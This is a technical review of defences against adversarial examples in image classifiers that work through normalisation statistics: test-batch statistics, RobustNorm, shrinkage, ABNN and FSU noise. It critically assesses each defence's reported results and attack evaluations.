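Awais and colleagues expected batch statistics to help adversarially trained networks less, because those networks' stored statistics already come partly from attacked images. On CIFAR-10 under PGD, batch statistics raised accuracy by 101.7% after natural training but by only 30.5% after adversarial training. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 153.4% and 38.1%.

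These gains are relative, so the rise from 23.1% to 46.6% counts as 101.7%. The same number of extra points gives a smaller relative gain when accuracy starts higher. Fifteen extra points would be a 65% gain starting from 23.1%, but only a 30% gain starting from 50%. Higher starting accuracy may therefore explain part of the decline, but the paper does not give the underlying accuracies for the adversarially trained networks.

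Nandy and colleagues tested two adversarially trained 50-layer ImageNet networks with 100-step PGD on 2,000 test images. For the network trained and attacked with an L∞ budget of 4/255, replacing the stored statistics with batch statistics raised robust accuracy from 34.2% to 41.1% and lowered clean accuracy by 2.0 points. For the network trained and attacked with an L2 budget of 3, robust accuracy rose from 35.4% to 37.0% and clean accuracy fell by 1.5 points, so this network gained about as much under attack as it lost on ordinary images.

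Their attack also did not use the full gradient. They made ten copies of each network and gave each copy fixed statistics from a batch of 500 randomly perturbed images. PGD averaged its gradients over the copies, and the live network then classified the resulting images with fresh batch statistics. The averaging made little difference, as the accuracy of the L∞ network was 41.5% with one copy and 41.1% with ten. The researchers explain that random perturbations changed the statistics so little that all the copies gave nearly the same gradients.

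In effect, they attacked one frozen copy of the network and transferred the result to the live one, while the version with stored statistics faced a full white-box attack. This comparison favours batch statistics, and an attack through the live batch could shrink or erase the gains. They conclude only that batch statistics often help robustness and do not harm it.

Some of the benefit may also come from using the same kind of statistics in training and at test time. Xie and Yuille changed training to match testing, using stored statistics for the last ten passes of adversarial training. On ImageNet this raised robust accuracy under PGD-2000 from 39.2% to 42.2%. Their network used fixed statistics at test time, so each image's full gradient could be computed without the rest of the batch. If consistency explains part of the gain from batch statistics, a defender can get that part without depending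 on other people's images.

### Batch size and the other images

Awais and colleagues found that accuracy with batch statistics fell towards zero when the test batches were small. The batch mean includes the image being classified, so subtracting it removes some of that image's own signal. Let the image have a channel mean of a, and let the other m − 1 images have an average channel mean of b. After the subtraction, the image's mean is

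a − (a + (m − 1)b) / m = ((m − 1)/m) · (a − b).

With 128 images in the batch, the layer preserves 99% of the difference between this image and the others. With two images it preserves half, and with one it preserves none. The value of b also depends on which other images are in the batch. If they are a random sample, b varies about four times as much in a batch of 8 as in a batch of 128. The weights were trained with large batches and cannot adjust to either change.

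Nandy and colleagues measured the effect using strong Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of 0.5, in place of an attack. Their L∞-trained ImageNet network classified just 0.4% of the noisy images correctly with stored statistics. With batch statistics, accuracy depended on the size of the test batch:

| Images per batch | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 11.5% | 28.1% | 37.1% | 41.4% | 43.3% | 44.8% |

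The limit also applies beyond photographs. *Adversarial Batch Representation Augmentation for Batch Correction in High-Content Cellular Screening* (2026), a paper on classifying microscope images of cells, notes that methods that update statistics at test time depend on batch size.

A defender can compromise by mixing the two sources:

μ = ρ · batch mean + (1 − ρ) · stored mean,

and likewise for the spread. With ρ = 0 the layer uses only stored statistics, and with ρ = 1 only batch statistics. In the noise experiment with batches of 512, accuracy was 2.1% at ρ = 0.1, 20.6% at 0.3 and 41.1% at 0.5. Mixing has another use, because hostile inputs in a batch can distort its statistics on purpose. *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) found that adding in the stored statistics reduced the damage.

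Another option is to estimate new statistics once and reuse them. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (Benz, 2021) did this for natural corruptions with as few as 32 sample images. This method suits fog or sensor noise, which stays much the same from one image to the next, but it does not work against an attacker, who can compute new perturbations against the new fixed values.

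The content of the batch matters as well as its size. *Towards Bridging the gap between Empirical and Certified Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (Nandy, Saha and colleagues, 2021) states that the images should come from the same source and cover several classes. If every image shows a dog, subtracting the batch mean removes some of what distinguishes dogs from other classes. A web service that handles each request separately has no suitable batch. A car's camera produces plenty of images, but they may all show the same stretch of road.

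A more serious problem for a security defence is that an attacker can submit a single manipulated photograph among ordinary traffic, whereas Awais and colleagues computed their statistics from batches in which every image was attacked. Suppose that one image in a batch of 128 is attacked, and that its perturbation raises a channel's mean by d. The batch mean rises by only d/128, so subtracting it leaves more than 99% of the shift in place. Because the batch statistics stay close to their clean values, the defence does almost nothing to correct the attacked image.

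### Fixed statistics with a guarantee

Re-estimated statistics have produced one result that no stronger attack can overturn, though it solves a different problem. Randomised smoothing classifies many copies of an image, each with fresh Gaussian noise, and returns the most common answer. Let σₙ be the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ the probability of the most common answer and p₂ that of the runner-up. No perturbation with an L2 length below

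R = (σₙ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

can change the smoothed answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σₙ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.84 and p₂ = 0.16, R is about 0.5. In practice the probabilities are estimates from a finite number of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds with high probability and not with certainty.

Smoothing needs a network that copes with Gaussian noise, but adversarially trained networks handle it badly. Nandy and colleagues therefore added noise of the right strength to a set of clean images, recomputed the normalisation statistics from them, and froze the statistics before certifying anything. The calculation uses no images from unknown users, and small test batches are no longer a problem.

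On CIFAR-10, replacing the stored statistics raised the share of images with a correct, certified answer at radius 1.0 from 28.5% to 42.8% for a network adversarially trained with L2 perturbations, and from 0.8% to 1.3% for a naturally trained network. The new statistics correct for noise that the defender adds, whose distribution the defender knows exactly. They do not have to undo the attacker's perturbation. Most of the robustness still comes from adversarial training.

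### RobustNorm and shrunken statistics

Because small batches ruin test-batch normalisation, Awais and colleagues designed an alternative layer called RobustNorm. It replaces the standard deviation with a power of the range r, the difference between the largest and smallest values in the batch. Leaving out the learned scale and shift, the formula is

output = (x − μ) / rᵖ.

The researchers used p = 0.2. The range for the batch of A and B is 14, and 14^0.2 is about 1.7, so A's outputs are about −4.1 and −0.6. Calculating the range doesn't require an estimate of the wider population, and they hoped that dividing by it would also limit extreme activations.

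A power as low as 0.2 makes RobustNorm's correction weak. If an attack doubled every activation in a channel, batch normalisation with batch statistics would cancel the change. RobustNorm's divisor would grow by only 15%, so the outputs would still rise by 74%.

Unlike the earlier swap of statistics, RobustNorm requires training the network with the new layer from the start. Under PGD attack on CIFAR-10, a 38-layer ResNet reached 72.3% accuracy with RobustNorm, against 20.8% with batch normalisation, and a 16-layer VGG network reached 79.3%, against 51.5%. But on ImageNet, RobustNorm reached 20.5%, only 1.5 points more than ordinary batch normalisation achieved with test-batch statistics and no retraining.

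A second version combines the range of the current batch with the stored mean, which makes it usable with small batches. Under PGD, it was as accurate as the first version on the 38-layer ResNet, at 72.5%, and more accurate on a 50-layer one, at 72.1% against 67.5%. Going back to the stored mean therefore did no harm on these networks, which is hard to reconcile with the theory behind the method. According to that theory, the stored mean should be outdated under attack because it comes from clean training images.

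The effect of p also suggests that the results may have more to do with weakening normalisation than with restoring the right statistics. The researchers picked 0.2 because training converged quickly, but later found that other values gave higher robust accuracy, such as 0.05 in the version with the stored mean. As p approaches zero, the division disappears and the layer only subtracts a mean. Weakening normalisation made networks more robust in other experiments too.

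The same doubts about the attack also apply here. Accuracy above 70% at about 5/255, without any adversarial training, would be extraordinary if it held up under AutoAttack. The journal version, *Adversarial Attacks and Batch Normalization* (Muhammad, Shamshad and Bae, 2023), describes RobustNorm more cautiously as "first steps towards a solution".

Ivolgina, Fletcher and Vemuri (2025), in *Admissibility of Stein Shrinkage for Batch Normalization*, keep the batch mean and variance but adjust them with a classical statistical method, James-Stein shrinkage. When someone estimates many means at once, pulling all the estimates slightly towards a fixed point reduces the total squared error on average. For a layer with C channels, the rule multiplies every channel's mean by

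1 − (C − 2) · s² / (sum of the squared channel means),

where s² is an estimated variance. With 64 channels, s² = 1 and a sum of 620, every mean shrinks by 10%. A related formula adjusts the variances.

Shrinkage provably still reduces the expected error when an adversarial perturbation adds to the sampling noise, provided the perturbation is random, averages zero, and is independent of the data. Real attackers compute the perturbation from the image and the network, so it is neither random nor independent. A smaller error in the estimated mean also doesn't guarantee a correct label.

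Ivolgina and colleagues nevertheless report more stable statistics and better robustness in their experiments, which include a standard ResNet on CIFAR-10.

### Statistics from a second network

*Adaptive Batch Normalization Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (Lo and Patel) proposes ABNN, a method designed to use statistics that an attack on the classifier would not disturb. ABNN runs two networks on the same image. The target network classifies the image, and a substitute network provides the statistics. The substitute is pretrained on a large, different dataset, and its weights stay frozen.

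After each block of convolutional layers, ABNN standardises the target's features and then gives them the substitute's mean and spread. If zₜ is a value from the target and the subscripts t and s mark statistics of the target's and the substitute's features, the output is

γₛ · [ σₛ · (zₜ − μₜ)/σₜ + μₛ ] + βₛ.

The scale γₛ and shift βₛ also depend on the image, because a trained component computes them from the substitute's features. Suppose a target map has the values 1, 1, 7, 7, with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 3. If the substitute supplies a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and γₛ and βₛ are 1 and 0, the output is 1.5, 1.5, 2.5, 2.5. An attack that raised the target map by 2 everywhere would not change this output, but one that raised the substitute's mean by 0.3 would raise every output by 0.3.

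The target network has to learn to work with the substitute network's statistics, so a defender cannot simply attach a substitute to a finished classifier. This training uses only clean data, so it takes less compute than adversarial training. If one pass through one network takes N units of compute, a training step takes 3N for a forward pass through both networks and a backward pass through the target, compared with 12N for adversarial training with five attack steps. These figures exclude the substitute's original training, which other projects can share. Every classification also needs a pass through both networks, which doubles the compute if they are the same size.

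For CIFAR-10, the target was an 18-layer ResNet and the substitute was a 19-layer VGG network trained on ImageNet. For video, Lo and Patel used UCF-101, a collection of 13,320 clips of 101 human actions, with a substitute trained on another video collection. On UCF-101, they compared ABNN with OUDefend, an adversarially trained video defence.

| Test | No defence | Adversarial training | ABNN |
|---|---|---|---|
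| CIFAR-10, clean | 93.4% | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD at 8/255 | 0.0% | 51.6% | 31.5% |
| UCF-101, clean | 93.0% | 62.0% | 68.3% |
| UCF-101, PGD at 1/255 | 0.0% | 58.6% | 43.4% |
| UCF-101, adversarial sticker | 7.0% | 13.6% | 24.4% |

On CIFAR-10, ABNN was 4.2 points more accurate than adversarial training on clean images and 20.1 points less accurate under PGD. On video it lost almost 25 points of clean accuracy compared with no defence, a large loss for a method promoted for preserving clean accuracy.

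ABNN compared best with adversarial training on the sticker attack, which lets the attacker change pixels freely inside a rectangle covering a tenth of each frame, like a printed patch stuck on the scene. OUDefend had been trained against small changes spread over the whole frame, and its protection carried over poorly to the sticker. Even here, ABNN, which had not been trained against any attack, misclassified three-quarters of the clips.

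These tests ran PGD for only five steps. That was enough to reduce the undefended networks' accuracy to zero, but ABNN is a more complicated target, with two networks and extra connections between them. Even the ordinary adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues lost another four points of accuracy when the attack went from seven steps to twenty. The paper doesn't report results for AutoAttack or for any attack longer than five steps.

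### Do the substitute's statistics stay clean?

ABNN's rationale depends on the substitute's statistics staying close to their clean values. Lo and Patel argue that these statistics are "relatively unaffected even under white-box attacks" because the attacker concentrates on the target network and because the substitute was trained on different data, which makes it harder for an attack to transfer. They give no measurements of the statistics.

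Neither reason is convincing for the attack described. The attack computed perturbations on the whole framework, so the gradient ran from the final answer back to the image through both networks. PGD follows whichever route raises the loss most, so it will shift the substitute's statistics if that is the easier route, even if it isn't designed to. The attack doesn't need to transfer either, because the attacker can differentiate the substitute directly. The paper's poster describes the substitute as a public model, so the attacker can probably download the same weights.

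The substitute is also a naturally trained network with no protection of its own. After every block, it supplies two statistics per channel plus γₛ and βₛ, all computed from the current image. The target may have learned during training to use these values as evidence about the class. If so, an attacker who controls them could influence the answer even if the correction removed every shift in the target's own statistics.

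An attack could aim at both networks explicitly. The attacker would take an image from another class, pass it through the substitute and record its statistics μ* and σ*. The attacker would then look for a perturbation δ within the budget that maximises

L(x + δ, y) − λ · Σ [ (μₛ(x + δ) − μ*)² + (σₛ(x + δ) − σ*)² ],

where L is the loss of the complete system and the sum runs over the substitute's channels and layers. The first term pushes the answer away from the correct label, and the second pulls the substitute's statistics towards those of the other class. A large λ at the start would move the statistics first. Setting it to zero later would let the attack concentrate on the label. The attacker would repeat this from several random starting points and with several other classes, using hundreds of steps, and count an image as broken if any attempt succeeded.

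A simple control experiment could test the rationale separately by recording everything the substitute supplies for the clean image, holding it constant, and letting PGD attack the target alone. If robust accuracy rose well above 31.5%, the original attack must have gained something by changing the substitute's output. If it stayed near 31.5%, the substitute's output was probably fairly clean in the original attack, but clean statistics were not enough to protect the target. No attack on ABNN or independent test of it appears to have been published since 2024.

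## How does adding noise to the statistics rebuild a feature map?

ABNN replaces a feature map's mean and standard deviation with values from another network. FSU keeps the values that the attacked image produced and adds random noise to both. It needs no second network or record of clean images, because the only outside information it uses is how much the statistics differ between the images in the batch. The noise widens the distribution of the statistics, as intended, but on average it does not bring any single map closer to its clean version.

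### From the statistics to the new map

FSU treats each channel separately. Let x₁, …, xₙ be the values of one input's feature map. FSU first computes the map's own mean μ and standard deviation σ, as instance normalisation does.

It then measures how much each of these two numbers varies across the batch. Let u be the standard deviation of the inputs' means in this channel, and v the standard deviation of their standard deviations. In the earlier batch, images A and B have means of 4 and 12 and both have a standard deviation of 3, so u is 4 and v is 0.

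Next, the module draws two independent random numbers, g₁ and g₂, from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and computes

new mean = μ + α · g₁ · u,

new standard deviation = σ + β · g₂ · v.

The defender chooses the intensities α and β. (This β has nothing to do with the learned shift in batch normalisation.) Finally, FSU standardises the map and rebuilds it with the new values:

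x̂ᵢ = (new standard deviation) · (xᵢ − μ)/σ + (new mean).

Take a map with the values 1, 2, 3 and 6. Its mean is 3 and its standard deviation is 1.871. Suppose that u is 0.5, v is 0.2, and both intensities are 1. Two possible pairs of draws give these results:

| Draws (g₁, g₂) | New mean | New standard deviation | Rebuilt map |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1, −1 | 3.5 | 1.671 | 1.71, 2.61, 3.50, 6.18 |
| −1, +1 | 2.5 | 2.071 | 0.29, 1.39, 2.50, 5.82 |

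FSU uses one pair of draws for the whole map, so it can only shift the map and stretch or squeeze it, like changing the brightness and contrast of a photograph. This preserves the pattern within the map. In both rows, the fourth value is still the largest, and the gap between the third and fourth values is still three times the gap between the second and third.

The exception is when the new standard deviation is negative, which the formula allows. The map's highest values then become its lowest. This is practically impossible in the example, where g₂ would have to fall below −9, but it is more likely in a channel that responds strongly to a few images and hardly at all to the rest. If such a channel has v = 0.2 and an image has σ = 0.1, any g₂ below −0.5 reverses the map, which happens 31% of the time.

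### An earlier use of the same formula

Li, Dai and colleagues had already used this formula, with both intensities equal to 1, in *Uncertainty Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022). They wanted networks to handle new kinds of images, such as sketches after training on photographs and paintings. A map's mean and standard deviation carry much of an image's style, including its colour, texture and contrast. Randomly changing these statistics during training exposes the network to many styles, so it learns to rely less on style.

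PACS is a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. When an 18-layer network was trained on three of these styles and tested on the fourth, adding noise to the statistics raised average accuracy over the four choices of test style from 79.0% to 84.1%. Accuracy rose from 74.3% to 83.6% on paintings and from 68.7% to 77.6% on sketches, but fell by about half a point on photographs.

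Their experiments also support scaling the noise by the variation in the batch. With noise of a fixed standard deviation of 1, accuracy on PACS fell to 76.9%, lower than with no noise. The best fixed value they tried, 0.1, gave 81.2%. On a second task, labelling the parts of street scenes, the best fixed value was 0.01, so a defender using fixed noise would have to tune it for each task. Giving every channel the same average amount of noise also worked less well, with 80.2% on PACS, which suggests that channels differ in how much variation the network can usefully learn to ignore.

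The noise described so far is added during training. Li and colleagues remove the module at test time, but FSU can also run while the network classifies images.

The two papers also disagree about how useful the statistics are for classification. Li and colleagues describe the style information in them as less relevant to the task, and train the network to disregard it. *Feature Statistics with Uncertainty Help Adversarial Robustness* argues that resampling the statistics recovers characteristics of the data that help classification. Both could be partly true, but a network that has learned to ignore the statistics gains little from having them repaired. If FSU helps a network that was trained with it, the benefit may come from the training, and switching the module off at test time would be an easy way to check.

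### The average output is the attacked map

Writing zᵢ for the standardised value (xᵢ − μ)/σ, the formula for the rebuilt map simplifies to

x̂ᵢ = xᵢ + α · g₁ · u + β · g₂ · v · zᵢ.

Standardising and rebuilding therefore amounts to adding two noise terms to the original map. Both random numbers average zero, so the average of x̂ᵢ over many draws is xᵢ. The two rebuilt maps in the table use exactly opposite draws, so they average to the original map, 1, 2, 3, 6.

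The FSU paper derives the same expected value. When the input is adversarial, xᵢ is the attacked value, so the rebuilt maps scatter around the attacked map. Suppose the clean map was 0, 1, 2, 5 and the attack raised every value by 1, moving the mean from 2 to 3. The noise brings the mean back to 2 or lower only when g₁ is −2 or less, which happens in about 2% of draws. It is equally likely to raise the mean to 4 or higher, which at least doubles the attack's shift.

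Test-batch normalisation and ABNN can cancel such a shift, but FSU removes none of it on average, however high the defender sets the intensities.

The same holds for the standard deviation. In the density plots for PGD, the attacked images had smaller standard deviations on average than the clean ones. FSU's new standard deviations are centred on the attacked values, so this average decrease remains.

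### How far the rebuilt values spread

For a fixed input and a fixed batch, xᵢ, zᵢ, u and v are constants and only the draws vary. The two draws are independent and each has a variance of 1, so

variance of x̂ᵢ = α² · u² + β² · v² · zᵢ².

In the example, the value 3 is at the mean, so its z is 0 and its variance of 0.25 comes entirely from the noise on the mean. For the value 6, z is about 1.60 and the variance is 0.25 + 0.04 · 2.57, or about 0.35. Values far from the mean vary more because stretching the map moves them further.

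The FSU paper gives different coefficients. In its first version, 1 + α² multiplies the term for the standard deviations and 1 + β² the term for the means. The letters seem to be swapped by mistake, since elsewhere in the paper α refers to the noise on the mean and β to the noise on the standard deviation. Which letter goes where makes no difference when the two noise intensities are equal.

The extra 1 has a more interesting source. It appears if the input's own mean and standard deviation also count as random, with the variances u² and v² that they have across the batch. With the letters corrected, and if the two statistics are uncorrelated, the variance for a given standardised value z is then

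(1 + α²) · u² + (1 + β²) · v² · z².

The second formula describes how rebuilt maps differ from one image to another, and its 1 represents differences that existed before FSU was applied. When both intensities are zero, the module returns every map unchanged, so the variance for a fixed input is zero, but the second formula still gives u² + v² · z². In the worked example, it gives exactly twice the true variance. Anyone who relied on it would overestimate the randomness an attacker faces on a single image.

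### Does a wider spread restore the lost distinctions?

The case for FSU starts from the finding that attacks narrow the distributions of the statistics, which may make images harder to tell apart. Adding noise spreads the statistics out again, which should restore some of the distinctions the network needs.

The paper supports the first half of this claim with a theorem showing that the module increases the variance of the statistics. This follows because the variance of a sum of independent quantities is the sum of their variances. The means start with a variance of u² across the batch and the noise adds α² · u², for a total of (1 + α²) · u². In a small batch, the sampled noise can still reduce the variance by chance, but the expected variance always increases.

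The theorem doesn't show that the images regain the differences they had before the attack. Suppose three clean images have means of 2, 3 and 4 in some channel, and an attack moves them to 2.5, 3 and 3.5. The variance falls from 0.67 to 0.17. Restoring it takes noise of intensity α = √3, which has a standard deviation of 0.71 on each mean. The spread is then right on average. But the attack had left the images in the correct order, and the noise swaps the first and third in 16% of draws and the first and second in 31%.

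Doubling each mean's distance from the batch average would give exactly 2, 3 and 4 without any randomness. Real attacks do not squeeze the statistics so evenly, so this correction would recover the clean values less well, but it would still keep the images in order. Comparing FSU with this correction, adjusted to produce the same spread, would show how much of any benefit comes from the spread and how much from the randomness.

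Even getting the spread right requires some knowledge of the attack. If an attack shrinks the spread to 80% of its clean value, an α of 0.75 restores it. The same α makes the spread 25% too wide for clean images, and the module does not detect whether a batch is clean or attacked.

FSU computes the rebuilt maps from the attacked batch and random numbers unrelated to the images, so the rebuilt maps cannot contain more information about the correct labels than the attacked batch did. In principle, then, no classifier working on the rebuilt maps can beat the best possible classifier working on the attacked ones.

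Actual networks are far from the best possible classifier, though, so noise could help. Setting negative values to zero turns both −0.2 and −1 into 0, which erases the difference between them. If Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5 is added first, their averages after this step are about 0.12 and 0.004, so some of the difference remains. Engineers use the same effect, called dithering, when they add noise to a signal before rounding it. Dithering needs an average over many draws to work well, but all the positions in an FSU map share the same draws, so one pass through the network provides few per channel.

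If the rest of the network were linear, noise would not correct a misclassified image in this way. Suppose an attack leaves the correct class's score 0.3 below its rival's, and the noise makes this gap vary with a standard deviation of 0.5. A single pass then gives the right answer 27% of the time, and a majority vote over many passes is almost always wrong. An unattacked image whose correct class leads by 0.3 would be misclassified in the same 27% of passes. The noise therefore corrects some attacked images but causes errors on clean ones, so any net gain has to come from the network's non-linear steps, from training, or from making the attack harder to compute.

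The size of the noise also casts doubt on the explanation that attacks succeed mainly by slightly shifting channel means. With α = 1, FSU typically moves an image's channel mean by as much as it already differed from the batch average. A network that stays accurate under such changes cannot depend much on the exact value of any one channel's mean. The explanation could still be right, because an attack can coordinate its shifts across hundreds of channels, which independent noise does not do. But it would then depend on particular combinations of channels, and FSU does nothing to identify them.

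### Noise on features and on weights

FSU belongs to a family of defences that add noise inside the network. *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2017) adds independent Gaussian noise to every value that enters a convolutional layer, both in training and at test time, and averages the network's predictions over several passes.

FSU's noise shifts a feature map's mean far more than independent noise does. If independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 is added to each of the 1,024 values in a 32 × 32 map, the positive and negative draws mostly cancel, so the map's mean moves by only about 0.016. FSU's noise on the mean is the same at every position, so it cannot cancel. With α · u = 0.5, it moves the mean by about 0.5, some 32 times as much.

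Independent noise, however, disturbs the pattern within the map, while FSU preserves it. A layer with 64 such maps has 65,536 values, but FSU's noise can change them in only 128 independent directions, a stretch and a shift for each map. A perturbation that works by changing the pattern, as attacks apparently can, therefore passes through the module intact except for the stretch and the shift.

The type of layer that follows also matters. Instance normalisation directly after FSU would undo all of the module's changes, because it would subtract the new mean and divide by the new standard deviation, but it would leave most independent noise in place. Batch normalisation with stored statistics would remove neither FSU's changes nor independent noise.

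Liu and colleagues also explain what noise does during training. For small noise with variance s², the average loss is approximately

loss without noise + (s²/2) · (sum of the loss's second derivatives with respect to the noisy values).

The first-order terms average out because the noise is as often positive as negative. Training on noisy features therefore penalises a loss that curves upward steeply around the training images. By the same expansion, FSU penalises curvature along the two directions per map in which it adds noise. Training with FSU should therefore make a network less sensitive to changes in brightness and contrast within its channels, as Li and colleagues intended, but it does not directly penalise curvature along other directions.

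Adding noise only at test time can sharply reduce accuracy. When Liu and colleagues added their noise to a 16-layer VGG network that had trained without it, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to about 20% with no attack, even with averaged predictions. Yet *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Nguyen, Lao and colleagues, 2023) reports only a minimal loss of accuracy from adding noise to the hidden features of pre-trained models. Its defence adds noise to chosen parts of the model and targets black-box attackers, who have to estimate an attack direction from the model's noisy outputs. The strength and placement of the noise probably explain most of the difference between the two results. FSU's scaling should help preserve accuracy, since it keeps the noise in proportion to the differences between ordinary images that the network already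 encounters.

Averaging over several passes also has limits. In tests by Liu and colleagues, 50 passes gave about 8 points more accuracy than a single pass under weaker attacks, and on clean images 10 passes were nearly as good as 50. Under strong attacks, the average did worse than a single pass. They suspect that most of the noisy copies were wrong in that case, so averaging only removed the few that were right by chance. Scatter around an attacked value should behave the same way once the attack has pushed the image well past the decision boundary.

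Rakin, He and Fan (2018), in *Parametric Noise Injection*, let the network learn how much noise to use. They add

noise = a · η

to each weight or activation, where η is Gaussian with the same standard deviation as the layer's own values, and training adjusts the factor a. With natural training, a shrank to 0.009 or less in every layer, because noise makes the training images harder to classify and nothing rewards the network for keeping it. The resulting network had 0% accuracy under PGD. With adversarial training, several early layers kept a substantial amount of noise, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 under seven-step PGD reached 45.9%, against 39.1% for adversarial training alone.

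FSU avoids this collapse because its intensities are fixed and the scale comes from the batch. However, training does not adjust the noise to improve robustness.

When Rakin and colleagues switched off the noise at test time, robust accuracy dropped to 31.5%, well below ordinary adversarial training. Their training had not made the weights more robust, so the benefit depended on randomness during the attack and the prediction. That pattern often means the noise only makes the attacker's gradients unreliable. Rakin and colleagues argued that this was not the main cause, but Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) later found in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the gain disappeared when the attack averaged gradients.

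The papers also disagree on where noise works best. Rakin and colleagues got 45.9% with noise on the weights, 43.8% with noise on the layers' outputs and 43.3% with noise on the input image. *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) instead found that noise in the layers outperformed noise in the parameters.

| Method | What receives noise | What sets its size | When it runs |
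|---|---|---|---|
| FSU | Mean and standard deviation of each map | Variation across the batch, times α or β | Training, attack and prediction |
| Li and colleagues | Mean and standard deviation of each map | Variation across the batch | Training only |
| Liu and colleagues | Every value entering a convolutional layer | A fixed setting | Training and prediction |
| Rakin and colleagues | Weights, activations or input | The layer's own spread, times a learned factor | Training, attack and prediction |
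| Nguyen and colleagues | Hidden features in chosen layers | Chosen by the defender | Prediction only |

### Where the module sits and when it runs

FSU sits between a network's existing layers. It takes the feature maps from one layer and passes rebuilt maps of the same size to the next, so the rest of the network needs no changes. The module has no weights to learn and takes very little time to run compared with a convolution.

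A defender can insert the noise module in more than one place. Li and colleagues tried their version at six positions in a residual network, from the first convolution to the last block, and on PACS using all six worked better than using any four. The noise accumulates across modules, because each one measures u and v on maps that earlier modules have already disturbed. The average output is guaranteed to equal the attacked map only for a single module. After the rebuilt map passes through a non-linear layer, its average can differ from the value the network would have computed without noise.

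The FSU paper uses the module in training, in attacks and in prediction, and also to fine-tune existing models. During training, the module exposes the weights to statistics that keep changing. During an attack, the attacker's gradients pass through the module and its random draws. These gradients are straightforward to compute because, for given draws, the rebuilt map is a smooth function of the original wherever σ is above zero. During prediction, the module makes the output random, so two passes over the same photograph may produce different labels.

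Results can depend heavily on which of these stages include the noise. In one experiment, Rakin and colleagues left the noise out when generating adversarial images for training but kept it in when updating the weights. Robust accuracy fell from 45.9% to 18.1%, clean accuracy from 84.9% to 71.0%, and the learned noise factor in one layer grew uncontrollably. The equivalent mistake when testing a defence is to compute the attack with the module switched off and then switch it on for the prediction, which turns a white-box attack into a weaker transfer attack.

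FSU also needs a batch of images at prediction time. With a single image, there is no variation between inputs, so u and v are both zero and FSU leaves every feature map unchanged. A defender who classifies images one at a time would have to store typical values of u and v in advance, which would also stop other people's images from affecting the amount of noise.

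## How well did noise on the statistics do in its authors' tests?

FSU adds noise to the attacked statistics without restoring the clean ones, so it has no obvious way to correct a wrong label. It still raised accuracy greatly under two attacks in its authors' tests on CIFAR-10, but hardly at all under AutoAttack. These results come from the first version of *Feature Statistics with Uncertainty Help Adversarial Robustness* (March 2025), which states that the code will be released.

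| Network | Attack | Without FSU | With FSU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturally trained | None | 92.2% | 91.6% |
| Naturally trained | PGD, ten steps, 8/255 | 5.3% | 69.0% |
| Adversarially trained, FSU added at test time | Carlini-Wagner | under 1% | 64–84% |
| Adversarially trained, then fine-tuned with FSU | AutoAttack | 46.8% | 47.1% at best, 45.4% with more noise |

### Natural training and PGD

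The PGD result would be remarkable if it held up. The noise raised the accuracy under PGD of a network trained without adversarial images from 5.3% to 69.0%, and lowered its accuracy on clean images by only 0.6 points. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues lost far more clean accuracy and was still less accurate under PGD.

The researchers ran an ablation, switching off parts of the method to see which mattered. Using FSU only in training had almost no effect on robustness, so training with it had done little to make the weights themselves robust. To improve robustness much, FSU has to be running when the attacker computes the perturbation or when the network classifies the result.

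The noise may repair attacked feature maps, as the authors believe, or it may make the attacker's gradients less useful. The ablation cannot distinguish these two explanations, because both require the module to be on. Parametric noise injection had raised the same doubt, and its gain disappeared when the attacker averaged gradients.

The paper also reports how many decisions FSU changed and how many it corrected. With ten classes, replacing a wrong label with a different one at random corrects it only one time in nine, so a change of label means little by itself. Without FSU, PGD left 94.7% of the images misclassified, so random relabelling could have corrected about 10.5% of all images. The actual gain was 63.7 percentage points. On most of these images the correct class must still have been a strong candidate, either because FSU restored it or because the attack on the FSU network had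 not pushed the image very far.

The attack settings make the second possibility quite likely. PGD took ten steps, each a tenth of the budget, or 0.8/255. If the attack starts from the clean image, a pixel can reach the limit of 8/255 only if all ten steps go the same way. This limits the attack only slightly against an ordinary network, whose gradient at a given image is always the same. But against FSU, each gradient depends on fresh random draws, and the paper reports no gradient averaging.

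Suppose that a single noisy gradient has the right sign for a given pixel 60% of the time and the wrong sign 40% of the time. Each step then moves the pixel by an average of

(0.6 − 0.4) · 0.8/255 = 0.16/255

in the useful direction. After ten steps the average progress is 1.6/255, a fifth of the budget. A hundred steps of the same size would add up to 16/255 without the limit, so most pixel values would end up close to it. The figure of 60% is only an illustration, but the arithmetic shows how a nominal budget of 8/255 can amount to a much smaller attack. The network would look robust even if the noise had repaired nothing.

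The baseline also suggests that the attack was fairly mild. Ten steps of PGD left this undefended network at 5.3% accuracy, whereas five steps at the same budget cut Lo and Patel's undefended CIFAR-10 network to 0.0%. The comparison is loose because the networks differ, but an attack that fails on some images against an undefended network will probably fail on many more against a randomised one.

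### Why the Carlini-Wagner result is misleading

The researchers also added FSU to networks that others had adversarially trained, without changing the weights. Accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner attack rose from less than 1% to between 64% and 84%, depending on the network.

The starting accuracy of below 1% is weak evidence of how robust the adversarially trained networks were. Carlini and Wagner's original attack has no fixed budget for the size of the perturbation, so it can fool nearly any network by making a large enough change. Robustness to it is therefore usually measured by the size of the perturbation it needs. The attack here was almost certainly not confined to a budget of 8/255, since adversarially trained networks keep far more than 1% accuracy under AutoAttack within that budget.

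The attack's confidence setting matters even more. If Z denotes the scores the network gives to the classes, the penalty in the attack's objective is a multiple of

max(Z(correct class) − highest Z(wrong class), −κ),

where κ is the confidence, the lead that the attack tries to give the wrong class. The researchers set κ to zero. As soon as a wrong class draws level with the correct one, the penalty has nothing left to gain, and the rest of the search goes into making the perturbation smaller. The finished image lies just past the decision boundary.

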